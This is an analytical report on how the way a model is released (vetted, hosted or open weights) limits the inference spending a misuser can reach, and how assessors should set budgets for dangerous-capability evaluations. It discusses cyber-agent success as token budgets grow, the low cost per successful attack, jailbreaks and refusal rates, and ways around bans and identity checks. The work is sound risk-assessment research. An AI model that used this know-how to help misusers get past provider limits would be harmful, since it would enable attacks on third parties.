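# How Access Conditions Limit What Misusers Can Spend on AI Inference

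## What an inference budget is and how models are released

An inference budget is the amount of computation that a person or group can use to run a trained AI model, measured in money or in tokens, the small units of text that these models process. Developers and government institutes work within such a budget when they test whether a new model could help people cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the release of a pathogen. A misuser, meaning someone who sets out to cause that harm with the model's help, also has a budget, and its size depends heavily on how the developer has released the model. A company that runs the model on its own machines can charge users, limit their use and refuse them access, but it has no such control over people who download a published model and run their own copies.

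### Tokens, inference and agents

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A million tokens is therefore about 750,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input. Training is an earlier expense that the developer bears, while inference costs money every time anyone uses the model. Providers usually charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, lists $8 per million input tokens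 and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest models. Many models also write intermediate reasoning that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills this as output, so a two-line answer can cost more than its length suggests. An inference budget in tokens counts all the tokens the model reads and writes.

A question typed into a chatbot uses few tokens, but an agent uses far more. An agent is a model inside a software loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result so that the model can propose the next action. Because the model retains nothing between calls, the software resends the whole history each time, including the original instructions, everything the model has written and every result so far.

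The arithmetic is simple. If each step adds *k* tokens to the history, then over *n* steps the model reads

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens per step and 100 steps, that comes to 10.1 million tokens, of which only 200,000 were new. The other 98 per cent is the agent's own history, read again. Doubling the number of steps to 200 roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million. (An agent that summarises or discards old material grows more slowly.) Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, who instrumented ten agent applications, describe the same quadratic growth in those that work in a loop of this kind.

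In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models through 500 software-repair problems, four times each. On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. In a breakdown of one model's spending, that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest category in every phase of the work was history the model had already read. The jobs were fairly short, since human experts estimated that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. Token use on the same problem could differ as much as thirtyfold between runs, so a token budget does not translate into a fixed number of finished tasks.

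A sum of money also does not buy a fixed number of tokens. Providers can store the processed form of earlier text in a cache and reuse it, which saves computation, and they pass on part of the saving. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a paper on automated research by coding agents, reports that cached input costs roughly a tenth of the normal rate at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At $8 per million tokens, the 10.1 million input tokens in the example above would cost about $81 without a cache and a little under $10 with one, excluding output and the charge for storing text in the cache. How much a user saves depends on the agent's design. Chang and colleagues found that Claude Code, a coding assistant that only adds to the end of its history, drew up to 99 per cent of its input from the cache, while a research agent that rearranged its material at every step drew 1 per cent or less.

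### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how far a model could help a particular actor towards a specified harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the actor matters because the same model may add little for a novice without a laboratory but a good deal for a trained expert who has one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists three main methods: automated tests; red-teaming, in which experts try to extract harmful help from the model; and uplift trials, which compare how people perform a task with and without the model.

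The results of all these methods depend on more than the model. CSIS notes that they vary with the prompts, the tools, the surrounding software, the time allowed and the skill of the user. Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out what a model can do, using tools, prompts, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and compute. One part of elicitation is setting the inference budget, which is how many tokens an agent may use before the software stops it and how many attempts it gets. The choice of budget can change the result. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rises with the budget on at least one cybersecurity benchmark.

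Evaluators usually set the inference budget according to their own funds and deadlines, so it may be lower or higher than what a misuser could spend. If an evaluator stops each attempt at 2 million tokens and the agent fails, but a misuser could afford fifty times as many, the failure is weak evidence of what the misuser could achieve. A developer faces no rate limits or bans on its own model, so it might run thousands of attempts and find that a few succeed. If the provider would have closed a misuser's account after the first dozen attempts, this result overstates the danger of offering the model through that provider, though it might still be right for a model that anyone can download.

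Some developers accept the principle that the two budgets should correspond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, quotes one policy under which elicitation resources should be extrapolated to those of the actors in the company's threat models. The graders gave it 75 per cent on this point and asked for more detail on what those resources are. Zhang sees a similar but wider problem in risk management before release, which routinely leaves assumptions about the adversary implicit or specifies them inconsistently. Zhang proposes that evaluators write down six attributes of the adversary before testing, including financial capacity and time horizon. That would help, but evaluators would still have to convert money and time into tokens, and the conversion rate depends on how people access the model.

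### Release modes, from vetted access to downloadable weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models released with their training data and code. Most of the finer distinctions matter little for a misuser's budget. A developer that lets outsiders use a model has three broad options. It can offer vetted access to named organisations, or hosted access to the public through a subscription app or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. People can use published weights on another company's machines or on their own, and these two cases differ enough to need separate rows.

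| How people use the model | Who can see the requests | Who can stop them | Can the developer withdraw the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The provider | The provider | Yes |
| Public hosted access | The provider | The provider | Yes |
| Weights on a third party's machines | The host | The host, on its own service only | No, though a host can end its own service |
| Weights on the user's own or rented machines | Normally only the user | Only the user, or a company that rents out the machines | No |

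Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an example of vetted access. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received an early preview from April 2026. In June, Anthropic released a version with added safeguards to everyone as Claude Fable, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model and the same price. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A misuser with plenty of money therefore still has no inference budget for Mythos without getting into an approved organisation or using its access.

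With public hosted access, anyone who signs up and pays can send requests, but every request passes through machines that the provider controls. According to Zhang, this control lets the provider update its filters, watch patterns of use, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole system down. However, providers see little of what customers do with the answers, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

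A company can withdraw a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Both modes were available again for version 5.2 in November. A shutdown like this cuts every user's remaining budget to zero, including a misuser's, but it cannot take back answers that people already have.

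Using a model hosted by a third party can look much the same to the customer as using the developer's own service, since the customer pays a company for tokens in both cases. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer, who trains a model, from the deployer, who serves it to users, and notes that they are often different. Once the weights are public, any firm with suitable hardware can become a deployer. That firm sees the requests and can refuse them, without the developer's involvement. Ansari discusses proposals for companies that supply computing power to keep records and verify their customers, and observes that this is harder for inference than for training, because a training run is one large job for an identifiable customer, while inference consists of many small, often automated requests. A customer banned by one host can also try another.

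Users who run a model's weights themselves have no provider overseeing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that they can host the model privately, send no data to the developer and pay only for compute, and that the developer cannot change or retire their copies. Users can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Sites that distribute models can delist one, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has saved. Licences do not reliably stop misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite licence terms that forbade it. The remaining constraint is the need for hardware and skill, which is substantial for the largest models.

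Tse and colleagues call the release of weights one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. An assessor's budget for a hosted model therefore has to remain valid only until the provider next changes its terms. A budget for published weights has to remain valid for as long as the copies are worth using, and computing power may become cheaper during that time.

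### The four limits on hosted access

Providers of hosted models limit what a user can spend in four ways.

- **Price:** the provider charges by the token or by the month, so the user's money runs out.
- **Rate limits:** the provider caps the requests or tokens that an account may use in a minute, a day or some other period.
- **Identity checks:** the provider asks customers to show who they are before it grants access, or before it grants more of it.
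- **Enforcement of usage policy:** the provider looks for prohibited uses, blocks the requests and bans the accounts behind them.

A third-party host can apply all four, but none of them binds a person who runs the weights at home, who faces hardware costs instead. A misuser with a given amount of money and time may therefore be able to use very different numbers of tokens depending on how the developer released the model. Anyone who assesses whether a model could help such a person do serious harm must first decide how large an inference budget to assume under each release mode.

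## Checking whether the budget matters for the harm in question

A limit on tokens protects people only if a misuser could do more harm with more tokens. An assessor should check this before estimating what misusers can spend, because the answer differs greatly between harms. Agents that break into computer networks succeed more often as their budgets grow into the tens of millions of tokens. A person who wants advice on a laboratory procedure may need only a few dozen answers, which cost a few dollars.

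### Cyber tasks and large budgets

The best evidence that budgets matter comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published results from their private sets of cyber tasks. Each ran models released by the end of November 2025 with far larger budgets than evaluators normally allowed. AISI let an agent use 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let it take 1,000 turns, or rounds of the agent's loop. Both condensed the older history so that an agent could carry on after filling the model's working memory.

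According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

*S*(*B*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *B*

Here *S* is the success rate, *B* is the number of tokens per attempt, and *b* is the gain from each doubling. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so *b* would be about 5.4 percentage points.

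An assessor can use a curve of this shape to judge how precise the assumed budget has to be. With the same *b*, raising a misuser's budget from 40 million to 60 million tokens per attempt adds about 3 points, while a tenfold increase adds about 18. A tenfold error in the budget can therefore change the conclusion, but a 50% error rarely will.

These attempts were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Evaluators spend much more in total because they run many tasks repeatedly, but a misuser with one target does not need to do this. AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to determine the true success rates, and that part of the gain may come from the software around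 the model.

AISI later extended the work to other fields and other measures. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. On short hacking exercises, AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the time horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase for 20 times the tokens. Models also appeared to improve faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the past year's models was about 60 per cent steeper.

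Long tasks can require a minimum token budget. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that, with enough tokens, a later test version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

To see whether this holds generally, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR and 78 cyber tasks, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The two rose together as a power law, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI says that, in round figures, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. Individual tasks vary widely around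 the trend, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best, but an assessor can use them to make a first guess at the tokens needed from an expert's estimate of how long the job would take.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two effects. More tokens may raise the chance of success on a given task, or a longer task may use more tokens, as it would take more of a person's time. A token limit affects misuse differently in each case. If an attack takes at least 30 million tokens, a limit of 10 million prevents a model from completing it in one run, although a patient misuser might save the agent's progress and resume later. If extra tokens only improve the odds on a short task, the same limit makes the misuser less likely to succeed, but success is still possible.

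### Cost per success

A low success rate is little comfort if attempts are cheap. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt with budget *B* costs *c*(*B*) on average and succeeds with probability *p*(*B*), then

cost per success = *c*(*B*) / *p*(*B*).

If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, each success costs $200 on average. A misuser with $200 could make 20 attempts and would have a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, of succeeding at least once. With $600, the chance would be about 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failures do no damage. This is reasonable for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer, but less so for an attack on a live network, where the defenders may notice the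 first attempt.

As the budget per attempt grows, the cost per success should first fall and then rise. Very short attempts cost little but almost never succeed. With very long attempts, most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult challenges, and suggest that evaluators look for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

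That lowest point can mislead if it comes from an average over many tasks. Agents solved 8 per cent of the tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, the cost per success on those tasks is infinite, however low it is on the other 92 per cent. An assessor should calculate the figure on tasks that resemble the harm in question.

*Beyond Success Rate* reports costs for Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 76.1 per cent of them with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 per cent with a cap of $2.10. The cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but these figures imply that each additional challenge solved under the higher cap cost about $4.60. A criminal who will take any victim would stop at the lower cap, while one who needs to get into a particular system would pay for the higher one.

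The cost per success in the same tests should be read alongside the refusal rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, but it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117, so a larger budget would not have helped. A larger budget also makes little difference on some security tasks. When the researchers gave DeepSeek v4 Flash the defensive task of investigating an attack from logs, doubling its spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

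### Where more tokens help less

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's later study, covers five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The researchers gave six models much larger budgets than published evaluations typically allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over performance at the typical budget, using the upper end where published budgets vary.

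| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
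| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. For a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens, AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on those two. HealthBench's usual budget is only 16,000 tokens, yet scores hardly changed when the researchers multiplied it by more than 600. All six models levelled off within the usual budget.

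A plausible reason is that a model answering a medical question can't find out whether its advice is right, whereas an agent attacking a computer can run its exploit, see whether it works, and then try something else. Results on Humanity's Last Exam give this explanation some support. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. But feedback made no significant difference on three of the other benchmarks, so the ability to check answers is a useful but imperfect sign that the budget matters.

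The HealthBench plateau describes only a single long run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate runs, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50 to 78 per cent. Someone still has to recognise the good answer, which a novice may be unable to do. But the advantage appeared at a total of only about 23,000 tokens, so a token limit would not prevent repeated runs either.

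Other curves from 2026 also show diminishing returns, but only some level off. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rates their solutions by Elo, the method used to rank chess players. Every system kept improving throughout the range, but each tenfold increase in budget eventually raised ratings by less than the one before. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau in models from every release period it covers.

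The model matters as well as the budget. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of TerminalBench, allowed models up to 32 times the original time limit. Small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks with the extra time, but their scores levelled off below those of stronger models. MIRI estimates that a developer who uses a tenth as much computation for training needs roughly 25 times as much at inference to compensate. A misuser with a weak model may therefore do worse than one with a strong model, even on a much larger budget, so an assessor needs a separate curve of performance against budget for each model.

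Biology has fewer curves of performance against budget, and none settles whether the budget matters. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) scores the risk of mutation designs proposed by models. The average risk score rose from 0.359 with no tools to 0.407 after one round of revision with biological design software, and to 0.475 after further rounds, though two models scored slightly lower. Because the rounds added tools as well as tokens, the rise does not show what tokens alone would do. *BixBench3* (2026) sets long data-analysis projects and has the longest runs and heaviest token use of any biology benchmark that its developers know of. The best agents scored only about 0.5. The runner-up, Kimi K3, cost about 58 per cent less than models with similar scores. So some biological work needs a large budget, at least when an agent does the work rather than a person who asks a model questions.

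### Harms that need few queries

Anthropic designed its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a person asking questions in mind. It expects non-experts who seek such weapons to need "dozens of queries over extended periods of time", meaning weeks if not months (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025).

Dozens of queries cost very little. Suppose a misuser asks 60 questions in a single conversation, and each exchange adds 2,000 tokens. By the formula in the previous section, the model reads about 3.7 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the conversation costs less than $35 without a cache. If the misuser starts a new conversation for each question, the total is less than $5. Spread over eight weeks, 60 questions is about one a day, and a rate limit low enough to prevent that would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

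A laboratory trial gives a better idea of how much people use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had the best models of the time with the safety filters off. Those with the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day over 39 sessions, or roughly 900 per person, which is well above "dozens". Yet the heaviest user consumed only 1.4 million tokens in the eight weeks, which would cost $56 even at Fable's output price of $40 per million.

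Access to the models did not significantly raise the share of people who completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent, against 6.6 per cent with the internet alone). On cell culture, the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used more tokens were not clearly more successful, but the estimate was so imprecise that heavy use could have doubled the odds of success or lowered them. The trial is therefore good evidence that novices in a laboratory use few tokens, but weak evidence that extra tokens would not help them. Newer models may also help more.

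On computer-based tasks, help from a model had a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours on the hardest problems and found that access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The novices' scores improved with time on most of the benchmarks, so longer use helped. But the model alone often did better than the novice using it, which suggests that the user's skill limited the results more than the number of tokens did. The models' knowledge is no longer an obvious limit either. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, outscored every human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge.

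Some pathways may need even less help than Anthropic assumed. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might quickly get a useful plan from a model and carry it out without further help. It thought this less likely than a long series of questions and left it out of its main analysis, but conceded that its protection is weaker in this case. Neither case comes near a token limit, so someone assessing budgets would reach the same conclusion about both.

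Refusals and bans can still stop people who need few tokens, because they depend on what someone asks, not how much. In a small trial by Anthropic, novices planned how to obtain a virus. Those who used a known jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, while those with an unguarded model did significantly better. The jailbreak apparently made the model's answers much less useful. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of every jailbreak. Some models also refuse less reliably. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent.

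### A test for the assessor

Estimating the number of queries is the easiest place to start because it requires no experiments. The assessor lists the steps at which a misuser would want help and asks a specialist how many exchanges, or how many hours of an agent's work, each would take. A step that a person could complete with a few hundred questions needs at most a few million tokens, unless the person asks them all in one long conversation. Almost anyone can pay for that, so the assessor should assume that the misuser has enough tokens and examine refusals and bans instead. Some pathways combine steps that need few tokens with steps that need many. For example, a misuser might need a handful of answers to choose a target and a long agent run to find a way in, and a limit on tokens would affect only the agent run.

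For the steps that an agent would carry out, the assessor should next ask whether the agent can check its own work. If it can run the code or test the exploit, the assessor should expect success to keep rising with the budget. If the only real test is an experiment that takes days, extra tokens may produce more plans without showing which works. The assessor then has reason to expect a flatter curve of success against budget, but should still measure it.

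To measure it, the evaluator runs the model on tasks like the one in question and records the success rate at widely spaced budgets, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. One long run can supply all these points, because the evaluator can note when each success came. The slope at the top shows whether the curve has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

*g* = [*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

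where *B* is the largest budget tested and *g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase. If success rises from 40 per cent at 50 million tokens to 43 per cent at 100 million, *g* is about 10. The researchers treat anything under 1 as weak growth, which is a strict standard. On their suite of 71 hacking tasks with five runs each, two late successes out of 355 runs are enough to exceed it. An assessor with few runs should look at the number of late successes as well as the slope.

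If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the measured score is only a lower bound. METR (2026) points out that a score "at the plateau" has no clear meaning when there is no plateau, and describes the alternative of fixing a target score and finding the spending needed to reach it. This method suits misuse assessment well. The assessor decides what success rate would be worrying, reads off how many tokens it takes, and asks whether a misuser could get that many under each release mode. If the curve levels off below the worrying rate, more money would not help a misuser with that model and software, though a better agent might. If the curve passes that rate within a few million tokens, limits on spending offer little protection. The assumed budget matters most when the curve crosses the rate at tens or hundreds of millions of tokens, which some misusers could afford and others could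 not.

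## Describing the misuser's money, time and skill

A curve of success against tokens describes a model and the software around it. An assessor can't tell which point on the curve matters without also knowing who is paying for the tokens. If breaking into a company's network takes $5,000 of tokens, a teenager with $300 can't do it, while a ransomware gang would compare the price with the likely ransom. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, treats misuse risk as partly a product of malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints. An assessor who assumes an inference budget therefore needs to describe the actor who would spend it, in enough detail that someone else could check the figure.

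### What to write down

Five facts about the actor affect the budget: money, time, skill, willingness to break the law, and access to other people's accounts or machines.

The relevant sum is what the actor would spend on inference, which is usually less than what the actor has. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also has to buy equipment and materials. A criminal after profit has a further limit, because attacks have to earn more than they cost. Suppose a gang expects $5,000 from each small business it extorts. Ignoring other expenses, it can spend up to $5,000 on inference per success. If each attempt costs $10, the gang breaks even when one in 500 succeeds. NIST suggests that evaluators of cyber capabilities take costs into account to approximate what a threat actor might pay for a particular kind of misuse.

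Time matters because providers set many of their limits by the minute or the day, so a patient actor can get more tokens from the same account. People also differ greatly in how long they will persist. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low, and they treat persistence as a distribution. One part of their model is a curve *p*(*t*), the probability that a novice succeeds after spending time *t*. Another is the distribution *w*(*t*) of how long novices are willing to spend. Together they give the average chance that an attempt succeeds:

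*P* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

Suppose 80 per cent of attempts last two weeks and have a 1 per cent chance of success, while the other 20 per cent last six months and have a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of success is then 2.8 per cent, and the six-month attempts account for 2 of those 2.8 percentage points. An assessor who considers only the typical two-week attempt would miss most of the risk.

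Skill has two parts, which need separate entries. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST lists scientific expertise separately from the ability to get and use AI models. The second includes building tools, fine-tuning on private data and getting around safeguards. A misuser may have either skill without the other, such as a virologist who can't set up an agent. Skill with models also lets a misuser buy more inference with the same money, because a well-designed agent reads more of its input from the provider's cache, which costs less.

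Anyone planning serious harm is willing to break the law eventually, but a cautious person may avoid smaller offences, such as using a stolen card, that could attract the police early. Others commit such offences routinely. NIST warns that people who want a model for hacking may use their existing hacking skills to get access to it. A group that does so spends a victim's money, so its own funds are a poor guide to its budget.

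Some misusers can also pass for ordinary customers. According to WDBO, a Florida news station, Anthropic found misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by actors including spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propaganda groups. A spyware vendor may be a registered company with a real bank account, so it could pass an identity check that would stop an anonymous criminal. The description should therefore record which identities and accounts the actor starts with, as well as what the actor would steal.

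### What current rules and policies require

The most specific requirement is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out how developers of the most capable models should assess them. Under Appendix 3.2 of the safety and security chapter, developers who sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools", along with fine-tuning and better prompts. Test-time compute is computation spent on inference, and scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent. At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario they are assessing.

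The appendix does not explain how to adapt rate limits. Since the aim is to avoid underestimating the model, the natural reading is that evaluators should remove limits that would hold back their tests. Copying the limits that customers face would defeat that aim, at least at this stage. The Code covers safeguards separately in Appendix 3.3, where developers assess how well their protections work and how far people have circumvented them. Appendix 3.4 supports this division by giving evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs. A developer can therefore first measure what the model could do for a well-supplied user, and then how much of that the terms of release would prevent.

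The matching rule sets a minimum, so evaluators may test with more tokens than any relevant misuser could buy. But the minimum depends on the scenario, which the developer writes under Measure 2.2 of the Code. A developer that considers only a poor novice has less to match than one that also considers a criminal group. The requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits how low the developer can set the minimum, but Appendix 3.2 contains no figure in dollars, days or tokens that an outsider could use to check the developer's choice.

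The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though they may use others. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for under-elicitation. A developer who is unsure what a misuser could spend should therefore widen the margin.

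NIST's approach lets evaluators make more of the correction after the test. It recommends that, when interpreting the results, they account for any extra effort or resources a threat actor could devote to the model. One way is to use the curve from the previous section. Suppose a model succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt, each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points, and the actor could afford 160 million tokens. Four more doublings would add about 22 points, so the assessor should assume a success rate of about 52 per cent. This correction is sound only if the curve keeps its slope beyond the tested range. Evaluators who can afford to match the actor's budget in the test avoid that assumption.

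When a red team tests a model's safeguards, NIST recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. If the team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. NIST also asks developers to consider each level of access an actor might have, from a limited API to the weights, and to find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. This is close to setting a separate budget for each release mode, though NIST suggests no amounts.

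NIST acknowledges that developers may be unable to accurately simulate a malicious actor's resources and time. It suggests that US government bodies, which hold sensitive information about real threat actors, should supply suitable profiles for chemical and biological risks. A developer without that help has to rely on public cases and expert judgement.

The guidance is voluntary and remains a draft. NIST published the second version for comment in January 2025 and was still citing it a year later in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST invited comments on a newer draft about automated benchmarks. One response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises that draft's coverage of limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost. These are limits on the test,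 so an assessor would still have to compare them with a misuser's means.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, describes threat actors by background and funding. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers help with new weapons for a well-resourced team, such as one with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models that could automate the work of top research teams against users backed by the most capable states, though it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

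### What evaluators disclose

Outsiders can check an assumed budget only if someone publishes it. AISI and Irregular published the limits and the average costs of their cyber runs, so readers can work out who could afford to repeat them.

NIST recommends that developers document the resources, level of access and time available to each red team, and describe capability tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Under the EU Code, developers send a detailed report on a model's risks to the regulator, the AI Office, and publish only a summary where one is needed. Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports that explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, with sensitive details removed. It is reasonable to withhold a detailed account of a promising attack, because it could help attackers. Knowing that a developer had assumed a misuser with $30,000 and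 two weeks would probably help them less.

A useful disclosure would include the assumed misuser's budget next to the evaluator's. For example, if the test allowed ten attempts of 50 million tokens each, the disclosure should also include how many tokens the misuser could obtain, and by what route.

### Actors in published work

Published descriptions of misusers are precise about different things. In the table, a dash means that the definition gives no figure.

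| Source | Actor | Money | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Novice, or "lone wolf" | Under $30,000 | Over two weeks | Little or no experience in the field |
| NIST | Lone actor or small group | Limited | – | Limited |
| NIST | Scientific expert acting alone | – | – | PhD or equivalent |
| NIST | Organised violent group | Some funding | – | Several members, perhaps with access to facilities |
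| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | – | – | Such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Anthropic | Well-resourced team | Millions of dollars | – | Support from recent PhDs |

Only Clymer and colleagues give figures for both money and time. These figures are definitions in a worked example, not evidence of what real misusers have. They cap the person's money but set a minimum for time, counting an attempt as serious only if it lasts at least two weeks. Their novice is inexperienced only in the field of the harm, such as virology, and could be a professional programmer, who would be a more capable user of AI than the word "novice" suggests.

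The two organisations describe different actors mainly because they use them for different purposes. NIST offers categories that developers can adapt. For cyber misuse, it sorts actors by motive and sophistication, separating state hackers from financially motivated criminals. Anthropic uses its actors to mark when stronger protection becomes necessary. In an account of how its policy has worked, Anthropic says that its current standard for releasing models, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, addresses actors with "relatively modest resources and expertise". The team's millions are at least 60 times the novice's $30,000, so a test that matches the novice's budget may be a poor guide to what the team could do.

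### Three actors for setting budgets

The following three actors cover most of this range. The figures for the novice's money and time come from Clymer and colleagues' definitions. Those for the other two actors are working assumptions, which an assessor with better information should replace.

| | Lone novice | Criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for inference | $30,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
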